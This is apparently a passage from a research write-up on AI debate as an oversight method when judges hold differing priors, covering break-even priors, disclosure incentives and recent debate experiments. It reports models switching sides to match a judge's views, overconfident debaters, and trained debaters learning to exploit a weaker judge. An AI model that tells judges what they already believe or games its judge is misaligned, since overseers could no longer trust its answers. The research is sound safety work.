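The break-even prior is a simple case of what statisticians call reverse-Bayes analysis, in which one starts with a conclusion and works out the prior it would need. As Held, Matthews and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse-Bayes methods for evidence assessment and research synthesis*, write it,

required prior odds = required posterior odds ÷ likelihood ratio.

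I. J. Good applied the idea in 1950 to extrasensory perception, a subject where believers and sceptics will probably never agree on a prior. Suppose someone correctly guesses a series of random digits. If the power, when real, makes every guess correct, each digit multiplies the odds that the power is real by 10. After three digits, the break-even prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and a sceptic can comfortably hold lower odds. After 20 digits, they are 1 to 10²⁰, and a sceptic who remains unconvinced has to defend even lower odds.

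Held and colleagues apply the method to seven trials of steroids in hospital patients with COVID-19. Together, the trials suggested that steroids cut the odds of death by about a third. To still doubt that there was any effect, someone with a sceptical prior centred on no effect would have needed to be 95% sure beforehand that steroids changed the odds of death by no more than about an eighth. Doctors can compare that prior with what they knew about steroids before the trials.

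Some statisticians object that working backwards from a conclusion to the prior it requires allows cheating, because a researcher can choose whatever prior produces the conclusion they want. That objection would be fair against a debater who found that "yes" needs a prior above 9% and then announced a prior of 10%. But a debater who only reports the 9% figure has not claimed that any prior is right, and has shown its opponent which claim to attack.

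### When the likelihood ratio needs a prior too

Disclosure assumes that people with different priors can agree on the likelihood ratio. Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, show why they may not. "The defendant is innocent" covers many scenarios, and the evidence may be more probable in some than in others. The probability of the evidence given innocence is therefore an average over these scenarios, weighted by how likely each one is if the defendant is innocent. Those weights are themselves priors. In symbols, the likelihood ratio is

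Σ *Lᵢwᵢ* ÷ Σ *Lⱼwⱼ*,

where each *L* is the probability of the evidence in one scenario and each *w* is that scenario's weight. The top sum covers the scenarios in which the claim is true and the bottom sum those in which it is false.

"The method doesn't beat the baseline" also covers more than one scenario. The benchmark may be fair, so that a useless method passes 5% of the time. Or it may favour anything new, so that a useless method passes 50% of the time. If real improvements pass 50% of the time in either case, the likelihood ratio depends on how probable a biased benchmark is when the method is useless:

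| Probability of a biased benchmark | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Break-even prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 9.5% | 5.3 | 16% |
| 30% | 18.5% | 2.7 | 27% |

Someone with a 20% prior for the method should answer yes in the first two rows and no in the third. The original debaters agreed on a ratio of 10, but that figure depends on a second prior, about the benchmark. A debater who reported only the ratio to a judge with doubts about the benchmark would be hiding that dependence.

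Even the likelihood ratio can depend on the choice of reference class. Aitken and Taroni discuss a murder in Hamilton, New Zealand, where a witness saw a man who looked Maori running from the scene. Police later arrested a Maori man whom the witness identified. If the defence says the witness identified the wrong man, the murderer was still probably Maori, and the expert should use the frequency of the DNA profile among Maori. If the defence says the accused ran away but someone else was the murderer, the murderer's ethnicity is unknown, and the expert should use the frequency in the whole population. DNA profile frequencies differ between ethnic groups, so the same match can have a different likelihood ratio under each defence.

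Lund and Iyer conclude that Bayesian theory gives a juror no reason to adopt an expert's likelihood ratio as their own. They want experts to report the range of ratios that reasonable assumptions produce, starting with strict assumptions and relaxing them step by step. *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* (2018) replies that they misunderstand the method, since everyone already agrees that jurors shouldn't accept an expert's ratio without thought.

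In a debate, disclosure can still be useful despite this objection, but it has to be longer. The debater can say that the break-even prior is 9% if the benchmark is fair and 27% if there is a 30% chance that it is biased. Each statement still has a ground truth. But real evidence may depend on dozens of such assumptions, and a complete disclosure could become too long for the judge to use.

### Will the opponent expose the dependence?

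The debater whom the judge's prior favours has an incentive not to disclose that the answer depends on that prior. Whether its opponent discloses this depends on what the opponent can gain by doing so.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies a decision maker who relies on people who can withhold facts but can't fake them. A shrewd, well-informed decision maker may need only one such person, because they can take silence as a sign that the missing facts are unfavourable to that person. If the decision maker is naive, competition between the parties doesn't generally bring out everything relevant, but it can if their interests are sufficiently opposed. Debaters in a zero-sum game who defend opposite answers meet that condition, since a fact that moves the judge towards one answer helps the debater defending that answer.

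Suppose a judge with a 5% prior has never heard of the ablation record. The debater arguing for "yes" shows that a prior based on the record would give a posterior of 91%, and the judge gives the record 20% of the weight in choosing a prior. The prior rises to 14%, and the posterior rises from 34% to 62%. "Yes" now wins, so its debater had an incentive to bring up the record.

Now suppose the judge has already considered the ablation record and rejected it. Hearing about the 91% doesn't affect this judge's answer. A debater with one turn left will do better to present a new fact that doubles the odds, which is enough to change the answer. Competition leads debaters to disclose that the answer depends on the prior when doing so would change the judge's mind. Even if it wouldn't, the company may need to know about the dependence, because the people who act on the answer may have different priors.

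Debaters are also likely to leave the prior unmentioned when they choose their own answers. Once both answer 34% in a feature debate, each scores zero whatever the judge ends up believing, so neither gains by mentioning the prior. If a system trained this way later answers users without a debate, it could have learned to say "34%" without warning them that other reasonable people would get 91%.

Limited turns can also discourage disclosure, because disclosing something uses up a turn. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) studies people with different priors who each decide whether to reveal what they know to a listener. Under some conditions, if revealing information has a drawback like this, each person reveals less when they expect others to reveal more, because they expect the others' information to bring the listener closer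 to their own prior anyway. Adding another speaker can then leave the listener worse off.

The company can reward disclosure by changing what counts as winning. It could publish a range of priors in advance, say 5% to 50%, and allow three answers: "yes", "no" and "it depends". "Yes" is correct if the method probably works under every prior in the range, "no" if it probably doesn't under any of them, and "it depends" if the break-even prior falls inside the range. A debater that answers "no" to the training-method question then loses as soon as its opponent points out that a 50% prior gives a 91% probability that the method works. This holds even if the judge is privately certain of the 5% prior, as long as the judge follows the rule.

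With this range, the correct answer is "it depends" at a likelihood ratio of 10 and "yes" at a ratio of 30, where the break-even prior is about 3%. Near an edge of the range, a small error can still change the correct answer, for example from "it depends" to "yes" at a ratio of about 19.

### "It depends" as a safe answer

If debaters could choose the range of priors themselves, they could nearly always defend "it depends on the prior", because for any likelihood ratio that is neither zero nor infinite, there is some prior at which the answer changes. A company would learn nothing from a debater who always gave that answer.

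Requiring numbers helps, because the judge can then reject an answer that gives no break-even prior and penalise one that gives the wrong figure. If a range of priors is published, "it depends" also loses whenever every prior in the range leads to the same answer. But the company may want the debaters to say how wide the range should be, and that judgement is much harder to reward.

A proper scoring rule rewards a debater for reporting its true credence when it has a single one. Suppose instead that a debater considers every probability from 34% to 91% reasonable, and judges each report by its worst expected score over that range. Under the Brier score (scaled so that 1 is best), reporting 91% could give an expected score as low as 0.45, and reporting 34% could give 0.59. Reporting 50% guarantees 0.75, so the debater reports 50%. It would do the same if its range were 10% to 90%, so the score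 can't distinguish the two ranges.

Letting the debater report a range instead of a number doesn't fully solve this. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane (2012) prove that no single real-valued score is strictly proper for such forecasts, meaning that none always makes the honest range strictly better than every other report. They find a rule that works with certain ways of making decisions, but it compares reports on one score first and uses further scores to break ties. This rule is hard to use in training, where a debater's reward is usually a single number.

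The theorem is about forecasters who report their own uncertainty and are scored on the outcome. It doesn't apply when the company fixes the range and the judge checks whether the break-even prior lies inside it.

### Choosing which priors to show

A debater can also mislead a judge with a disclosure in which every number is correct. Two debaters could describe the same test like this:

| Debater's aim | Priors it shows | Posteriors |
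|---|---|---|
| Persuade the judge that the method works | 20%, 35%, 50% | 71%, 84%, 91% |
| Persuade the judge that it doesn't | 1%, 2%, 5% | 9%, 17%, 34% |

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) makes the general point that even when a debate reaches the correct verdict, debaters may still be free to choose which correct claims to present, and so influence what else the judge learns.

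The break-even prior offers some protection because each likelihood ratio has only one. A judge who sees the first row alongside "the answer changes at 9%" can tell that the row leaves out every prior that gives "no". The company could also let each debater add one prior to the other's table. The broad-class debater would add 5% to the first row, and the narrow-class debater would add 50% to the second.

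ENFSI similarly requires its experts to consider at least two competing accounts, usually one from each side, and forbids choosing them to maximize the likelihood ratio. Experts should also avoid switching to an easier question after seeing the results. In one of its examples, the prosecution alleges that a suspect kicked in a double-glazed window. If he did, the expert would expect to find many fragments from both panes on his clothes, but finds only two, both matching one pane. Reporting only that these fragments match would be misleading, because finding so few counts against the allegation.

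A debater could make the same switch by reporting the likelihood ratio for "the method wins on this benchmark" when the company had asked whether the method really beats the baseline. The ratio for the easier claim might be enormous, and the break-even prior tiny, but the company would learn little about its actual question.

### Who supplies the prior?

Disclosure leaves the company with a decision to make, and sometimes the decision doesn't require it to choose between the debaters' priors. Suppose that adopting the new method brings a gain if it works and a loss if it doesn't. The company should adopt it when the posterior odds exceed the loss divided by the gain. Dividing that threshold by the likelihood ratio of 10 gives the prior odds needed:

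| Loss compared with gain | Posterior needed | Prior needed | With a 5% prior | With a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% | 2.4% | adopt | adopt |
| Equal | 50% | 9% | don't adopt | adopt |
| 20 times as large | 95% | 67% | don't adopt | don't adopt |

Both debaters should recommend the method if a failed switch would cost the company little, even though only one of them thinks it probably works, and both should advise against it if a failure would be ruinous. If a debater also disclosed how high the prior must be to justify switching, given the company's actual costs, that would often end the dispute.

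In the middle row, somebody has to choose a prior. English courts leave that choice to the jury. For drug trials, FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) covers how companies should use Bayesian methods when they apply for approval, though it is a nonbinding draft and not yet in force. According to Healthcare Economist's *How does FDA recommend using Bayesian Statistics to inform Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2026), the draft describes how companies should state their priors and success criteria in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient prior after seeing the results.

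An AI company could likewise record its prior, and its reasons for it, before it tests a training method. Debaters can then correctly answer the question "Given our recorded prior, does the method probably work?", although a poor prior will still lead to poor decisions. If the company can't agree on a prior, it can weigh the effort of running another test against the harm of choosing wrongly.

A member of the public who asks a trained system the same question probably won't have recorded a prior. The system could explain that the answer changes at a prior of 9% and ask whether the user finds a prior above or below that more plausible. If it uses a default prior to save the user the trouble, whoever set the default has chosen the answer for everyone who doesn't change it.

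## What do experiments with conflicting prior beliefs show?

The feature-debate calculations predicted that debaters trying to win would answer from the judge's prior. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give some evidence about whether language models do this, and about how much a debate changes the views of judges who already have an opinion.

### Which side do models choose?

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* provides the most direct evidence. It used subjective questions with no answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist realises that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it. The debaters were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, all released between May 2024 and May 2025.

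To find out what a model believed, the researchers asked it each question five times and took its most common answer. They then reworded the questions and dropped any where a model changed its answer, leaving 145 of the original 300.

Before a debate, a model read a description of the judge. The researchers had written the description so that the judge would probably disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might face a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice. The model then chose which side to defend, with the goal of convincing this judge.

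All four models often abandoned their earlier view and took the judge's side after reading a description of the judge, but rarely did so without one. If the description had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000.

The models also switched in consultancy, where a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often as consultants, while o3 and GPT-4o switched more often in debates. So facing an opponent did not consistently make models more likely to stick to their own beliefs.

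This result fits the prediction that debaters will answer from the judge's prior, but the experiment is only a rough test of it. The models chose between two sides and never gave a probability, so we can't tell whether the narrow-class debater in the training-method example would say 34% to please a judge with a 5% prior. The prompt also told the models to win, so they may have treated the choice of side as part of a game. The experiment does show that a model told to win often won't argue for what it otherwise says it believes.

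### Are sincere debaters more persuasive?

The same researchers then ran the debates with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model, as the judge. They told it to be objective and did not give it the persona described to the debaters. A debater might therefore prepare for a vindictive judge and then argue before a neutral one, so the results don't show whether switching sides helped it win.

The researchers measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which chess players also use. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

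1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, o3 had a rating of 110.7 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had −88.3, so o3 should have won about 76% of their debates. It won 80%, and each model argued both sides of every question. On questions without a clear answer, the result of a single debate may therefore reflect the debaters' skill more than the merits of the answer.

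The researchers also rated each model separately for debates in which it defended its own belief and those in which it argued against that belief. Every model rated higher when defending its own belief. The researchers take this as support for Irving and colleagues' claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

Another possible explanation is that the judge shared the debaters' beliefs. The four models seem to have shared many opinions. For instance, they consistently put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise. If the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, agreed, a debater defending its own belief was usually defending the judge's belief too.

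The judge's consistency makes this plausible. It judged each question 24 times in the simultaneous format, with different debaters on each side, and on average it chose the same answer 84.5% of the time. Coin flips would give about 58%. The researchers conclude that the judge's prior beliefs probably played a substantial role. Some answers may also have been easier to defend, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sincerity from the effects of the judge's prior and the strength of the case.

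In another comparison, GPT-5-chat, released in 2025, read pairs of arguments that one model had written for opposite answers to the same question. It tended to rate the argument against the writing model's own belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest one explanation, that lying takes effort and leads to more elaborate stories, at least in people. An unpopular position may also need more explanation. Either way, a judge who scores the quality of arguments could reward a different debater from a judge who picks the more convincing side.

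The order of speaking also mattered. In the sequential format, the second debater could read the first one's latest argument before replying, and had the last word. Each pair of models had 290 sequential debates, so an unbiased judge would have chosen the second speaker about 145 times, but in five of the six pairings the judge did so far more often.

With this judge, Kovařík and Carey's check of reversing the speaking order would often give a warning even if nobody's prior was at fault. Simultaneous debates avoid the problem because researchers can swap the order of the arguments before showing them to the judge.

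### People with opposing views on COVID-19

If debaters often argue for what the judge already believes, it matters whether a good opponent can change the judge's mind. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 34 people who held mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of them. Participants judged whether claims about the disease were true, before and after an exchange with GPT-4o. Two copies of the model debated the claim in half the sessions, and a single copy argued as a consultant for a randomly chosen answer in the rest.

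The researchers ran 448 sessions of each kind. This table shows how often the participants were right:

| Participants | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

People with mainstream views and sceptics both became about seven points more accurate after a debate. Those with mainstream views did much better after debate than after consultancy. For the sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points and could easily be due to chance.

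These results are encouraging, but the two groups were almost equally accurate before the debates. A person's general view of COVID-19 therefore had little effect on how often they were right about particular claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks, and someone who believes masks work could still get this wrong. The debates may have had to overcome much weaker priors than the two labels suggest.

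Participants' confidence in their first answer better indicates how strong their priors were. Among people who started with a wrong answer, 61.5% of those with low confidence switched to the right one after a debate, compared with 50% of those with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those with high confidence. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern. Someone who is 55% sure of a wrong answer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2 to change their mind, while someone who is 85% sure needs a ratio of nearly 6.

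Consultants changed people's minds more often than debates did, but frequently from a right answer to a wrong one. Participants who started with a wrong answer switched about 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the truth, and those who started with the right answer switched about half the time when a consultant argued for a falsehood. If the experiment had measured only how far arguments move priors, consultancy would have looked like the better method.

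The debaters could also cite scientific sources, and the researchers chose claims that experts had already checked against journal articles. A debater could show a relevant finding to a person who was wrong about masks. The judge in the training-method example would have no comparable source for deciding which reference class to use.

### Deference to the AI

A judge may also have a prior about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied 192 people who knew that a model was right most of the time but not always. The models were versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023. Each participant answered four difficult questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each answer, talked to the model and then revised their probabilities.

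On average, participants raised the probability they gave to the model's preferred answer from 53% to 81%, which multiplies the odds by about 3.8. This is fairly close to the threefold increase that would be justified by learning the answer of a source that is right three times out of four, as the model was on the four questions. The odds rose about 2.2-fold when the model was wrong, compared with 4.5-fold when it was right. Even so, participants' final answers were right 71% of the time, while always accepting the model's answer would have made them right 75% of the time.

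Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, in effect a one-turn debate. They deferred to the model less than the other group did, raising the odds of its answer about 2.9-fold instead of fivefold. They were also more accurate on questions where the model was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not clearly better, and their final probabilities were on average further from the truth than the other group's.

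So hearing both sides made people less deferential but not better judges overall. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, participants searched online to check long answers from GPT-4 and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. A company that uses debate would therefore benefit from hiding which answer its AI system prefers. Otherwise the debater defending that answer gains an advantage from the system's reputation.

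### Judges with assigned beliefs

In 2026, some of the researchers who had let models choose sides ran a larger experiment, described in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, debated pairs of true and false statements about little-known developments in science and technology. The researchers assigned the sides and did not tell the debaters what the judges believed.

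The statements were chosen so that a general belief would act as a prior for a more specific one. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that a crash in 2000 happened on a test flight than on a commercial one. About half the human judges started with a false general belief.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate about the statement they were judging. After consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could be due to chance. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may just be a return to that level. Another group read a debate and then answered a question on a different part of the same topic. Their accuracy was 58.4%, which is not clearly better than guessing.

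Judge models responded less well. The researchers gave each one a true or false general belief in its instructions, and then showed it the debates. The results differed between models:

- Claude Sonnet 4 went from 91% to 93% accuracy with a true belief, but from 13% to 8% with a false one.
- GPT-5.2 also became more accurate with a true belief, but fell from 17% to 6% with a false one.
- Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with both, and rose from 4% to 20% with a false belief.

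For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, the two groups of judges disagreed more after reading the same debates. This is hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule if the judges agree on the strength of the evidence, because the same likelihood ratio should move everyone in the same direction. The judges may have given the arguments different likelihood ratios depending on what they already believed. They may also have been playing a role, since the instructions told them to answer from the assigned point of view but to change it if they heard strong enough reasons. The researchers point out that a model could find these instructions contradictory.

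Whatever the cause, these judges would be a poor source of rewards. After the debates, Claude Sonnet 4 with a false belief chose the false statement about 92% of the time. A debater rewarded according to its decisions would learn to defend whatever that belief implied, even when the facts contradicted it.

Results for judge models also seem to depend on how researchers give them beliefs. Rahman and colleagues gave judge models detailed personas that matched their human participants. These models reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with about 70% for both people and models without a persona.

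The 2026 experiment also tested juries. In one version, three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 served as judges, reading a debate and then discussing it. Two held one general belief and the third held the other. A judge in the minority changed its answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for a judge in the majority. When the three had to agree, the rates were 53.8% and 5.1%.

The discussion contained no new evidence about the claim, so when judges in the minority gave in, it was mostly because they were outnumbered. Those who were right gave up their answer more often than those who were wrong. Juries made up of different models showed the opposite tendency, though with three judges this could be due to chance. Increasing the jury from three models to seven made no reliable difference.

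Human juries did best when they voted without discussion and the researchers gave more weight to confident votes, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weighting votes by confidence is useful when more confident jurors know the facts better. But in a dispute about reference classes, it would give the most weight to whoever was surest of their prior.

### Confidence in winning

Weighting votes by confidence, or asking debaters to state their confidence as Irving and colleagues suggested, helps only if that confidence is reasonably accurate. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) gives reason to doubt that it is, since two opponents can't both be likely to win the same debate.

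Different priors could explain some of this. If the narrow-class debater thinks the judge will probably favour the narrow class, and the broad-class debater thinks the opposite, each could sincerely expect to win without making an arithmetic error.

One group of tests rules out that explanation by having a model debate a copy of itself. In one version, the prompt states that both debaters have the same ability, so the model's chance of winning is exactly 50%. In another, the model must also end each speech with a public bet, from 0 to 100, on its own victory. A copy that bets more than 50 is overconfident or bluffing, because the prompt gave it the correct probability.

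A debater's confidence in winning also differs from its credence in the claim. The narrow-class debater could be 91% sure that the training method works and still expect to lose before a judge with a 5% prior. Researchers who want to know whether models report their own credence would have to ask about the claim separately, preferably before assigning sides, since people in debating competitions start to believe facts that support their side once they learn which side they must defend, even before the debate begins.

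### Experts who went on disagreeing

Most of these experiments used short exchanges. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes, and each debater in the 2026 experiment had three turns of up to 100 words. Perhaps people with different priors would agree if they had more time.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 specialists and generalist forecasters who disagreed about the danger that AI poses over the next century. A forecasting tournament the year before had revealed large disagreements between the two groups about major risks to humanity. The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) reports that the participants still disagreed after arguing at length.

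The extensions of Aumann's theorem suggest that the participants should have converged if they had shared a prior and exchanged honest estimates. Different priors are a natural explanation for their continued disagreement. But some participants may have had experience they couldn't put into words, and others may have given too little weight to their opponents' judgment.

This group was small and chosen because its members disagreed, so we can't use it to estimate how often long arguments fail. It also had no judge and no prize for winning. The result does suggest that time alone is not enough to resolve such disagreements. Rahman and colleagues' participants often changed their minds within minutes when a debater could cite a study of masks, but no existing study settles what AI will do over the next century.

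### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all debate experiments use questions with known answers. In the best-known ones from before 2025, the debaters could read a text that contained the answer, and the judge couldn't see it. Researchers can use an answer key to measure accuracy, but not to decide how to score answers of 34% and 91% when each follows from a defensible prior. The experiment in which models chose their own side had no answer key, but its researchers recorded only which side a model preferred.

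A search of research published up to October 2026 found no experiment that asks debaters to disclose their priors to a judge. Two experiments use parts of the idea. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), several models solve a logic puzzle by working out each player's role. Before the discussion, they state their confidence in each answer, and they can revise their answers afterwards. But the puzzle's rules determine the solution, so models that reason correctly have no prior to disagree about.

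*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) comes closer to a dispute about priors. A model writes an imaginary debate between two forecasters, one who gives an event a high probability and one who gives it a low one, then identifies the cruxes, the questions that account for their disagreement. This could help debaters disclose why they disagree. However, the model is instructed to look for specific factual questions. In the training-method example, it might identify whether developers had left failures out of the ablation record as a crux, but it could miss a disagreement about which reference class to use once everyone knows the facts.

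Researchers could test the training-method example by showing debaters the favourable test and both records and asking for the probability that the method works. Half the debates would have a judge with a 5% prior and half a judge with a 50% prior, and the debaters would know which. A debater that reports its own credence would give both judges the same number. One that answers from the judge's prior would tell the first judge 34% and the second 91%. A debater that discloses that the answer depends on the prior would give both judges both figures and the break-even prior of 9%.

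The debaters would also need training on the judge's decisions, because the safety argument is about the behaviour that such training produces. The experiments on choosing sides and on assigned beliefs only prompted existing models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues that trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge. Accuracy on mathematics problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. An answer key can expose this in mathematics, but when the correct answer depends on the prior, a debater that had learned to copy the judge's prior could look exactly like one that had learned the right answer.
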